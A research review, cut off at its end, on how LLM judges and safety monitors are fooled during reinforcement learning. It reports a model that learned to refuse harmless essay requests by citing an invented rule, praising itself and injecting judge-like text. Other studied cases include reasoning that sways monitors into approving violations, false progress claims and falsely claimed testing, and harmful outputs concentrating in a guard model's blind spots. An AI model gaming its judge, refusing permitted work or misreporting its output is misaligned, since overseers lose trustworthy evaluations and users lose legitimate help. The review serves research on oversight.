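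Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use the term more narrowly, for models that switch to an answer because of a hint in the question and then justify it without mentioning the hint. That reasoning is both motivated and unfaithful. Probes trained on the models' internal activity before they had written any reasoning identified these cases about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of reasoning. Probes trained on activity at the end of the chain did better. The internal activity contained evidence of what drove the answer that was often missing from the written reasoning.

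### A judge that approves only after reading the reasoning

Howe and Carroll next tested whether motivated reasoning would mislead a judge. They used the original Llama-3-8B as a small monitor and gave it the constitution and the trained model's final answer, first without the model's reasoning and then with it. They counted the answers that violated the constitution and that the monitor rejected without the reasoning but approved with it. This number rose over training in all five settings.

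Each of these cases is a flip, but the rising count somewhat overstates the trend, because the models were also breaking the constitution more often, which gave the monitor more chances to be wrong. The count leaves out any cases where the reasoning helped the monitor catch a violation it would otherwise have missed, so it shows that the reasoning can do harm, but not that the monitor would judge better overall without it. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once.

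With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model that reasoned before its verdict, only 0 to 2 of about 60 test cases showed the same flip, regardless of training length. In a separate task, this model also rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. In 46 of 50 cases, its rating was within one point of the rating given by one of the two authors. Llama-3-8B had done poorly on this task, and the authors disagreed with many of its ratings.

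The larger judge's good result is to be expected, since the model it was judging had only 8 billion parameters and had learned to reason in a day of training. Tu and colleagues' results with DeepSeek-V3.1 suggest that the advantage may disappear when the judge and the model are closer in ability. Companies also often use small, cheap models as monitors. Howe and Carroll doubt that passing difficult cases to a larger model would solve this, because a small monitor persuaded by the reasoning won't flag the case as difficult.

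### Whether the judge should see the reasoning

A chain of thought can reveal an aim that appears nowhere else. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors of AI agents with and without access to the agents' reasoning, and found that access helped when an agent stated a hidden task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that monitors detected much less when they saw only the final answer.

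The best test of how both claims and style affect judges comes from web agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 records of agents at work and rewrote only their reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. When the new reasoning claimed progress that had not happened, the judges GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V called failed tasks successful 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Rewriting the reasoning in a more confident tone, without false claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. Specific claims also had more effect than changes of style in Zhou and colleagues' additions to harmful responses.

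Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of false progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. More reasoning by the judge also helped. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted about 36 points more failures with 1,000 thinking tokens, and 22 points more with 8,000. This result is more encouraging for reasoning judges than Hwang and colleagues' result, possibly because the judge could check the claims against screenshots. However, the benefit against the confident tone shrank again at the largest token budgets.

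Removing the agents' reasoning would stop this kind of manipulation, but it also made judges recognize fewer real successes, with a drop of up to 13 points for o4-mini, probably because they had trouble working out what some actions were for. Most of the other defenses in *Gaming the Judge* had a similar drawback, which suggests that they made the judges stricter without making them better at telling success from failure.

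A safety judge that reads chatbot responses usually loses less by not seeing the reasoning. A finished phishing email, for example, is usable whatever reasoning produced it. Ri and colleagues found that reassuring reasoning has only limited influence on the response, so it is also weak evidence that the response is safe. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a case where the WildGuard classifier labeled a model's reasoning safe and its answer harmful. The reasoning had relied on an academic purpose and planned to avoid real harm, but the answer contained exactly what the model had planned to avoid.

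A judge's access to the model's reasoning matters more when a response can look harmless but serve a harmful aim, as with computer code that has a deliberate flaw. Giving the judge this access during training also risks teaching the model to hide its bad thoughts, as noted for deliberative alignment.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that preserving access to reasoning is worth the effort only if it clearly improves on monitoring actions alone. The same comparison could be applied to individual verdicts. A small judge could read each response twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send it to a larger judge whenever the two verdicts differed. This would catch the cases that Howe and Carroll counted without relying on the small judge's own uncertainty, though it would double the compute needed for the first check. It would not help against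 a defence in the response itself, because the judge would read that defence both times.

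## A model that learned to invent rules for its reasoning judge

In the experiments described so far, people or other models wrote the misleading material, or it emerged from training that rewarded something else. A model rewarded by a judge can also discover such material by itself, as Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale saw with reasoning judges. One of their models learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a made-up rule, and praise itself for obeying it. The judge used in its training gave it high scores, and so did a much larger judge.

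These judges graded general quality, not safety. They accepted needless refusals of harmless requests, and the experiment did not test whether they would accept harmful content.

### One large judge and its imitators

No program can check whether an essay is good, so Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI, as what they call the gold-standard judge and treated its scores as correct. They prompted it to give each output a whole-number score from 0 to 9 and to put faithful execution of the user's instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They also told it to rate very poorly any output crafted to win a high score, because models in a preliminary study had produced such outputs.

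They used gpt-oss-120b's scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought as well as its scores, a step called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

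Here s is the gold-standard score, ŝ is the smaller judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that is off by one point gets a reward of 0.99, and one that gives no valid score gets −1. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly. Malformed judgments fell from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

The finished judges supplied the reward for training three small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gave a 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the reward was 8.4.

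gpt-oss-120b never supplied this reward. It scored the models' responses to 1,000 held-out requests at various points in training, which made it a reference judge, one that measures results and stays out of the reward. But it was not a fully independent check, because the judges it was checking had learned from it.

### Opposite results from similar judges

Most of the models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell steeply. This pattern is the standard sign that a model is exploiting its judge, which researchers usually call reward hacking. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

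The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also ended up giving almost the highest possible scores. This time, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave a result in between. The scores from gpt-oss-120b still fell after their peak, but they peaked higher and fell less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

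The judges' accuracy on fixed test data would not have predicted this. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen3 judges are about 10 points more accurate with reasoning than without it on RewardBench, a standard test for judges. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning helped, but much less after they trained both kinds of judge on gpt-oss-120b's scores. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did.

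From the scores alone, the reasoning judges looked like a solution to judge exploitation. The problem became visible when the researchers read the responses.

### The invented rule

One user asked for at least 350 words about which habits to change to become successful. The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write essays or personal development plans. It then added a line that made the response look finished. After that line, it wrote a comment approving of the refusal, gave the text of the supposed rule, and repeated many times that the request had broken the rule.

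The model had written the rule to fit the user's request, which was for 350 words about habits, so the rule forbade 350-word texts and advice on habits. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 of this model's responses and found the same strategy throughout. They describe it as a mixture of needless refusal, inflated self-assessment and prompt injection, which is text written to look like part of the judge's instructions. They did not test these parts separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

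gpt-oss-120b gave the response a 9, and its chain of thought makes the error fairly easy to follow. It begins by quoting the user's request and then states that the policy disallows a 350-word essay. Neither the judge's prompt nor the user's request contains such a policy, so the judge almost certainly took it from the response. It then quotes the refusal but stops at the false ending, although its instructions were to treat everything between two markers as the response.

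Next, the judge says that the refusal is correct and that it includes a clear reason and an offer of alternatives, repeating the response's comment on itself almost word for word. The judge also decides that a refusal satisfies the instruction that an output should contain no more and no less than the user asked for, because the policy forbids the essay. Finally, it responds to the warning about outputs crafted to win high scores by writing that there is "no adversarial content", without giving a reason.

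The judge's reasoning covered most of the right questions. Its decisive mistake was to take the rules from the response it was grading. Once it had accepted the invented rule, a high score followed.

### What carries over to a safety judge

Refusing to write an essay breaks no safety rule, so a judge that checks only for safety would be right to pass this refusal. To get harmful content past such a judge, a response would instead have to invent a rule that permits the content. Liu and colleagues' study doesn't show a model learning to do this, and the idea that one would is conjecture.

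There are reasons to doubt it. A safety judge usually has the written policy and can check whether it contains the cited rule. The judges in this study had only general criteria, and may have treated invented rules as real platform rules that they had not been given. Llama-3.1-8B had also learned to refuse requests before the experiment began, so refusals probably appeared early enough for the judge to reward them. Invented rules that permit harmful answers may be much rarer at the start. If only safety is rewarded, a model has little to gain from excusing a harmful answer, because a plain refusal already earns the reward. It has more to gain when a second reward favors helpfulness.

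The judge's mistake applies to safety judging more directly than the model's trick does. A safety judge makes the same mistake if it accepts a response's claim to be exempt from a rule without checking it, because the response then determines which rule applies. It also makes this mistake if it repeats a response's claim to comply instead of assessing compliance itself.

The result also suggests that testing a judge with fixed excuses can make it look safer than it is. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, stayed within its noise floor when Zhou and colleagues added their nine short texts. They did not adjust those texts to the judge's verdicts, whereas the Llama model had adjusted its responses to a judge's scores for over a thousand steps.

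### Slow at first, then sudden

Liu and colleagues think the sudden rise in scores shows that the models had found an effective strategy after enough exploration. Before training can reinforce a trick, the model has to produce it by chance and the judge has to accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as a trick's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses in each training step, p is the share of those responses that use the trick, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts the trick as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the average number of rewards the trick earns per step.

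They tested this with maths judges that accept certain empty answers, such as a lone symbol. They planted these answers in the models' earlier training data so that the answers would appear often enough to study. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of those 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, and it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

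Suppose a training step has 256 responses, 1% of them use a trick, and the judge accepts it 80% of the time. The trick earns about two rewards per step, so it would take roughly 250 steps to earn 500. If only 0.25% of responses used it, that would take nearly 1,000 steps. In practice the pace increases because each reward makes the trick more common, so the trick stays rare for a long time and then spreads quickly.

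Self-praise seems to be one of the slower tricks for a model to learn. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this deliberately by giving a small model a bonus whenever it praised its own response. When trained to follow instructions, the model began to exploit the bonus at around step 478, compared with step 116 for a bonus that favored certain words. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good responses than in poor ones, so ordinary improvement in the responses didn't help to spread it.

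The model may have faced a similar obstacle in learning to invent rules. A bare refusal to write an essay should score badly, and refusing earns a high score only when the judge accepts the reason given. This would explain the delay, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often the trick appeared at each step.

### High scores on a public benchmark

A trick that works on one judge could reflect that judge's quirks, so Liu and colleagues also tested the trained model on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark with different requests and a different judge. That judge, GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model and picks the better one. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, which means GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about nine times in ten.

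A second version of the Llama model did even better. It trained with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, and its reward for each response was the share of the other responses in the group that it beat. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so this training took roughly six times as long. The table shows how both versions compared with leading models of 2025:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
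|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, rated answers from the pairwise version of this small model well above its own. The scores are corrected for style to keep models from winning through length and formatting. Without the correction, the pairwise version scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the correction removed only a small part of its advantage.

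The trick worked less well for the models that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The version trained with the scoring judge also did much worse on the hard prompts, which are mostly about software engineering and maths. Several things could explain that drop, since the baseline there is a stronger model, o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer before judging.

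Arena-Hard scores also didn't reflect the damage in Wang and colleagues' experiment with self-praise. After training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward the same patterns that their model had learned to exploit.

### Requirements that the user never made

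One example from the pairwise version shows how GPT-4.1 went wrong. A user asked, in a single sentence, for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The trained model wrote a short script, then restated the request as if the user were speaking again. The restated request added requirements for the headings, the final word and the exact code, which was the code the model had just written. The model then answered the expanded request, wrote that it had met every requirement, and repeated much of this, with many false signs that the text had ended.

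GPT-4.1 listed seven user requirements, all of which the trained model had added. The competing answer, from o3-mini, was a script with explanations, command-line options and usage instructions. GPT-4.1 marked it down for having the wrong format, using the wrong library and lacking the final word. It also faulted o3-mini for not using the required script, although o3-mini had no access to that requirement. It described the trained model's long, repetitive response as concise and rated it significantly better.

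GPT-4.1 had been told to write its own answer first, which should have given it something to compare the candidates against. The answer it wrote was the trained model's script, line for line, including a call to a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library the script uses, does not appear to have. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have made the same mistake by coincidence. The script would probably crash, although the trained model had stated that it was tested.

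The value of an independent answer is easier to measure in mathematics. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a judge accepted 71.9% of a model's wrong answers to school maths problems when the prompt merely told it to recompute the solution and compare. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even with the model's answer still in view. A judge that truly works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so:

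false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own solving accuracy

This judge got about 93% of the problems right, which puts the limit at about 7%. A rate of 71.9% means the answer under review had influenced the judge's solution. GPT-4.1 also wrote its answer first, but copied anyway. This may be because the maths problem stayed the same whatever the candidate wrote, while the trained model in the screenshot example had rewritten the question. Committing to an answer doesn't help much if the question came from the response.

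### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied several features of the judges to find out why the reasoning judges had produced such different results. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed test data, using a measure called Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and what happened to the trained models' scores from gpt-oss-120b:

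| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Failed to stay high |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Failed to stay high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Failed to stay high |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.88 | Worst of the three reasoning lengths |
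| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 85.99 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 8B, distilled, about 982 tokens | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |

Distillation made the clearest difference. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well without distillation as with it (85.10 against 85.94), but models trained with the undistilled judge showed the same kind of exploitation as those trained with non-reasoning judges. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough, and the judge also had to learn to reason like gpt-oss-120b. Training with an ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning judge, which had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's judgments, improved gold-standard scores very little.

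Rubrics were meant to pass on some of gpt-oss-120b's knowledge without its reasoning. For each request, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of things to look for, which a non-reasoning judge used in training and when it supplied reward. This judge had the highest agreement in the table, but models still exploited it. Because gpt-oss-120b wrote the lists from the request alone, a smaller judge could learn from them what a good answer should contain, but not how gpt-oss-120b reacts to a particular response, including a misleading one.

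Longer reasoning went with better gold-standard scores, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The judge with the shortest reasoning also had less training data (125,000 examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others) and started with lower agreement. The models trained with it reached high rewards sooner, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell further. The medium judge did better, especially with Qwen2.5-7B. A reasoning chain of 982 tokens presumably also reproduces more of gpt-oss-120b's way of judging than one of 43 tokens, so the effect of length may partly be another effect of distillation.

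A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the trained model's word probabilities move away from the original model's, did not help. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold-standard scores showed similar exploitation at each. But they tested the penalty only with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and the Llama model. It might work differently against invented rules, which are very different from what the original Llama model would normally write.

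Rewriting the gold-standard judge's prompt failed too. The researchers changed its format and structure, described the specific trick, and put rules against it in the system message, which models are supposed to give more weight. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the trick after several attempts.

A similar instruction did work in Wang, Shi and colleagues' *OPD Before RL* (2026), where a judge checked science answers against lists of criteria. One model had learned to claim that its answers met the criteria. In one case, it described a physics derivation instead of giving one, claimed that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and received a perfect score. Another model's response, which contained actual equations, received 0.648. A keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the first model's responses. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for them, that model's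 overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The difference may arise because a derivation is either in the text or not, so a judge that ignores the claims will detect that it is missing. But a judge that accepts that a rule forbids the essay will no longer count its absence as a fault. Neither study trained a model against the improved prompt, so a model might still learn to get around it.

### Two judges with the same weakness

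Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much better at producing models that score well with the gold-standard judge. That is true, but every judge in the main comparison eventually gave the models trained with it nearly top scores, and the Llama model's scores did not reflect good responses. At least in that case, the reasoning judge did not prevent exploitation, and the model found a trick that also worked on gpt-oss-120b.

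The usual test for judge exploitation is whether a second judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw this on medical questions. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward, rose to 72%. They note that a fixed bias in either judge could not make the scores diverge this way, but acknowledge that the second judge is not ground truth and that the test cannot rule out errors that change as the trained model changes. Such errors occurred in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where gpt-oss-120b made more errors in the Llama model's favor as the model improved its trick, and the scores never diverged.

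Some invented numbers show why close agreement can make this worse. Suppose the training judge and the gold-standard judge each accept 5% of bad responses, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 90.5% of bad responses (both reject 90.25% and both accept 0.25%). Training pushes the model towards bad responses that the training judge accepts, but the gold-standard judge catches 95% of them.

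Now suppose the two judges share most of their errors, so that both accept the same 4% of bad responses and each accepts another 1% alone. Their individual error rates are the same as before, but they now agree on 98% of bad responses. If the model learns to produce the bad responses that the training judge accepts, the gold-standard judge will accept 80% of them. A developer who chose the training judge for its agreement with the gold-standard judge would prefer this pair, even though the gold-standard judge is now a much weaker check.

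Distillation may have had this effect by giving the smaller judges gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its strengths. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits an opposite result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). The gold-standard judge for creative writing in that study gave verdicts without reasoning. The smaller reasoning judges agreed with it more often on fixed data than the non-reasoning judges did, but the non-reasoning judges trained models that it rated higher in seven of eight comparisons. In both studies, the judges that worked in the same way as the gold-standard judge produced the higher-rated models overall.

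The comparison is not exact, because the two kinds of judge in that study were also trained by different methods. Raychev and colleagues suggest that similarity to the gold-standard judge could explain part of the advantage, but they have not tested this. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the non-reasoning judges' models in only 42, about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's best model began with the same line, and the gold-standard judge still rated them highly.

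Shared errors are common even among judges that have not learned from each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

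effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

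Training can increase this overlap because it favors errors that are convincing in general. Zhou trained a model against its own verdicts on school maths problems. The model went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. A panel that required all three families to agree accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after it.

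A second judge that checks something different may be more useful than one that is merely stronger. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the training judge on medical and science questions, with detailed lists of criteria. Strong judges from three companies preferred the trained model when they used the same lists, but judges without the lists preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete by the lists' standards but less accurate and less concise. For the Llama model, even a program that only looks for refusal phrases, like the one in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of safety judges, would probably have flagged the repeated refusals to write harmless essays.

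## Safety training against a judge with blind spots

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns when a judge rewards it for safety instead of general quality. They trained two small chat models on harmful requests, rewarded responses that a safety judge rated safe, and tracked the harmful responses that the judge missed.

None of the judges that supplied the reward reasoned before giving a verdict. The main one, Jev, is a commercial service from TypeSafe that answers a fixed question with a probability and writes no text. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev opened to early users in September 2026, and TypeSafe has not disclosed its architecture or training data. Its main attractions are speed and price. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured a median response time of 0.15 seconds and a price 277 times lower than OpenAI's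 GPT-6. Both matter in training, which needs many verdicts. Each of Lee and colleagues' runs produced 76,800 responses, and Jev's fees for a basic run came to about $2.

### Confident misses

Given a request and a response, Jev estimates p, the probability that the response meaningfully helps someone cause harm. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so if p is 4%, Jev is 96% confident that the response is safe. A developer can accept Jev's verdict when its confidence reaches a threshold and use a stronger judge otherwise. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 93%, the lowest level at which at least 95% of the accepted verdicts were right on 100 responses with human labels.

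A confident miss is a harmful response that passes this gate as safe because Jev puts the chance of harm below 7%. The stronger judge never checks these responses, so they form a blind spot.

On the WildGuard test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and confidently flagged no harmless ones. Raising the gate to 99% would reduce these misses to 1.9% but would send 63% of all responses to the stronger judge, up from 19%. A newer version of Jev still confidently passed 29 harmful responses on the same data.

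Other guard models share much of Jev's blind spot. When Lee and colleagues set Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to pass on the same share of uncertain cases, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 cases Jev had missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three.

### The share that passes and the amount that passes

During training, Lee and colleagues used two reference judges to decide which responses were harmful. The primary judge, Qwen3Guard, labels responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. The last label is for content that reasonable policies might treat differently (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Lee and colleagues counted only the "unsafe" label as harmful. The second judge was gpt-oss-120b, set to reason briefly.

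They then calculated two rates. The gate-pass rate (GPR) is the share of the remaining harm that passes:

GPR = confident misses / harmful responses

The passed-harm rate (PHR) measures the amount of such harm relative to everything the model writes in answer to harmful requests:

PHR = confident misses / all responses to harmful requests

It follows that the PHR is the GPR multiplied by the proportion of responses that are harmful. The two can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows:

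| | Responses | Harmful | Confidently passed | GPR | PHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Later, concentration | 1,000 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.9% |
| Later, escape | 1,000 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 2.4% |

In the second row, training has removed three quarters of the harmful responses that the judge rejects (from 85 to 21) but only 40% of those it passes. Users would see fewer harmful responses of both kinds, even though the share that the judge passes has doubled. Lee and colleagues call this concentration, because a larger share of the remaining harm is in the judge's blind spot.

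In the third row, the amount of harm that the judge passes has grown, which the paper calls escape. Total harm has still fallen from 100 to 60, so a developer who looked only at the total could miss the problem.

### What happened during training

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 32 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. About 40% of the prompts were harmful requests. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, for which the model earned reward by not refusing.

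They tried several rewards for the harmful requests. The basic reward was 1 − p, where p was Jev's probability that the response was harmful, so a response rated 20% likely to be harmful received 0.8. A pass-or-fail version gave 1 if p was below 50% and 0 otherwise. Other conditions used WildGuard's probability, gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts, or Jev with gpt-4o-mini deciding the uncertain cases. Another condition kept Jev's probability and added a reward for helpful answers to the other prompts.

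The table compares Llama's first 50 steps with its steps 150 to 299. Each reward has two rows because the researchers ran it twice with different random seeds.

| Reward | GPR, by Qwen3Guard | PHR, by Qwen3Guard | PHR, by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness | 16.1% → 15.2% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41% |
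| | 10.9% → 27.8% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.84% → 0.45% |
| Jev, pass or fail | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| Jev, with gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 14.2% → 18.1% | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.03% → 1.11% |
| | 11.0% → 19.6% | 1.65% → 2.27% | 0.92% → 1.19% |
| gpt-4o-mini's verdicts | 12.4% → 26.2% | 1.67% → 2.71% | 1.03% → 1.17% |
| | 10.4% → 19.8% | 2.17% → 2.60% | 1.41% → 1.29% |
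| WildGuard's probability | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

Eleven runs, including those with the Qwen model and some variations in training settings, used Jev's probability as the reward. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 by Qwen3Guard's labels, with statistical significance in seven, and in ten by gpt-oss-120b's labels. The share usually rose, so the general pattern was concentration.

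The fall is somewhat surprising, because a harmful response that Jev confidently passes already receives a reward above 0.93 out of 1, which leaves little to gain by avoiding it. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, analyze a different kind of training, in which a model learns only from the answers that a judge rejects. They predict that errors will level off near the initial error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the judge misses. In the first row of the table, about 10.3% of early responses were harmful and 14.3% of those passed, which puts that floor at about 1.5%. The actual rate fell to a third of that. Llama may have learned general caution from the harm that Jev caught, but using a probability as the reward also gave it some reason to avoid harm that Jev passed.

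When Jev's verdicts were reduced to pass or fail, the rate of harmful responses that passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, the only significant increases according to Qwen3Guard's labels. The trained models still resisted HarmBench attacks better than the original Llama did, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted this reward.

### What a pass-or-fail reward hides

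With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO's advantages depend only on q, the fraction of the group that passes, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows:

advantage of a passing response = +√((1 − q) / q)

advantage of a failing response = −√(q / (1 − q))

If seven of the eight pass, each gets +0.38 and the one that fails gets −2.65. If all eight pass, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one of the eight contains working instructions for a crime and Jev rated it only 5% likely to be harmful.

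Using the probability as the reward preserves the difference. Suppose seven responses are refusals that Jev rates 1% likely to be harmful, so each gets a reward of 0.99. The eighth is the harmful response, which Jev rates 5% likely to be harmful, so it gets 0.95. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.013, so the harmful response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the refusals get +0.38. The advantages would be the same if Jev had failed the harmful response outright.

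A probability reward can therefore discourage a harmful response that Jev confidently rates as safe, as long as Jev rates it slightly more suspicious than the alternatives. If Jev rated it slightly less suspicious than the refusals, training would encourage it just as strongly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) warns that GRPO can magnify trivial differences between fractional rewards in this way, but describes this as a worst case.

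With the pass-or-fail reward on Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups for harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was Jev's probability. The model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Each step had about 13 groups for harmful requests, so the model learned from roughly one of them, instead of three or four. The problem tends to grow as training succeeds, since *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that more and more groups then consist almost entirely of passing answers.

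Lee and colleagues also describe the remaining pass-or-fail signals as oversized, because rewards within those groups had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability. But GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which puts the advantages on the same scale, so the shortage of informative groups is the more convincing part of the explanation.

Silent groups can't be the whole explanation. When gpt-4o-mini decided only the uncertain cases, 74% and 77% of groups were silent, about the same as with the plain probability, but the amount of passed harm still rose, though not significantly. Another factor may be that the pass-or-fail reward is the same for a response that Jev rates 40% likely to be harmful as for one it rates 1% likely. Training therefore pushed the model less toward caution, and in the first pass-or-fail run the proportion of harmful responses barely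 changed, from 17.1% to 16.5%. With the probability, it fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. "Escape" therefore describes where the harm ended up and doesn't imply that the model found a trick to move it there.

The evidence for blaming the form of the reward comes from one model. Passed harm also rose on Llama with gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts, though not significantly, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to Jev. On Qwen, passed harm fell slightly with those verdicts. Lee and colleagues did not try Jev's pass-or-fail reward there, nor did they test rewards with three or five levels on any model, which might keep most of the benefit of the probability.

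### Medical and mental health requests

The rise under the pass-or-fail reward was largest on medical and mental health requests, at 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on everything else. When Lee and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, only the health increases were significant. But health requests made up a tenth of the harmful requests, so they accounted for about a third of the total rise.

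The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b's labels show no significant change on health requests. Advice of this kind is also hard to judge. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of mental health counselling by chatbots, a language model's harm ratings matched those of individual experts 80% to 87% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because one label was far more common than the other.

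### Refusing first, then complying

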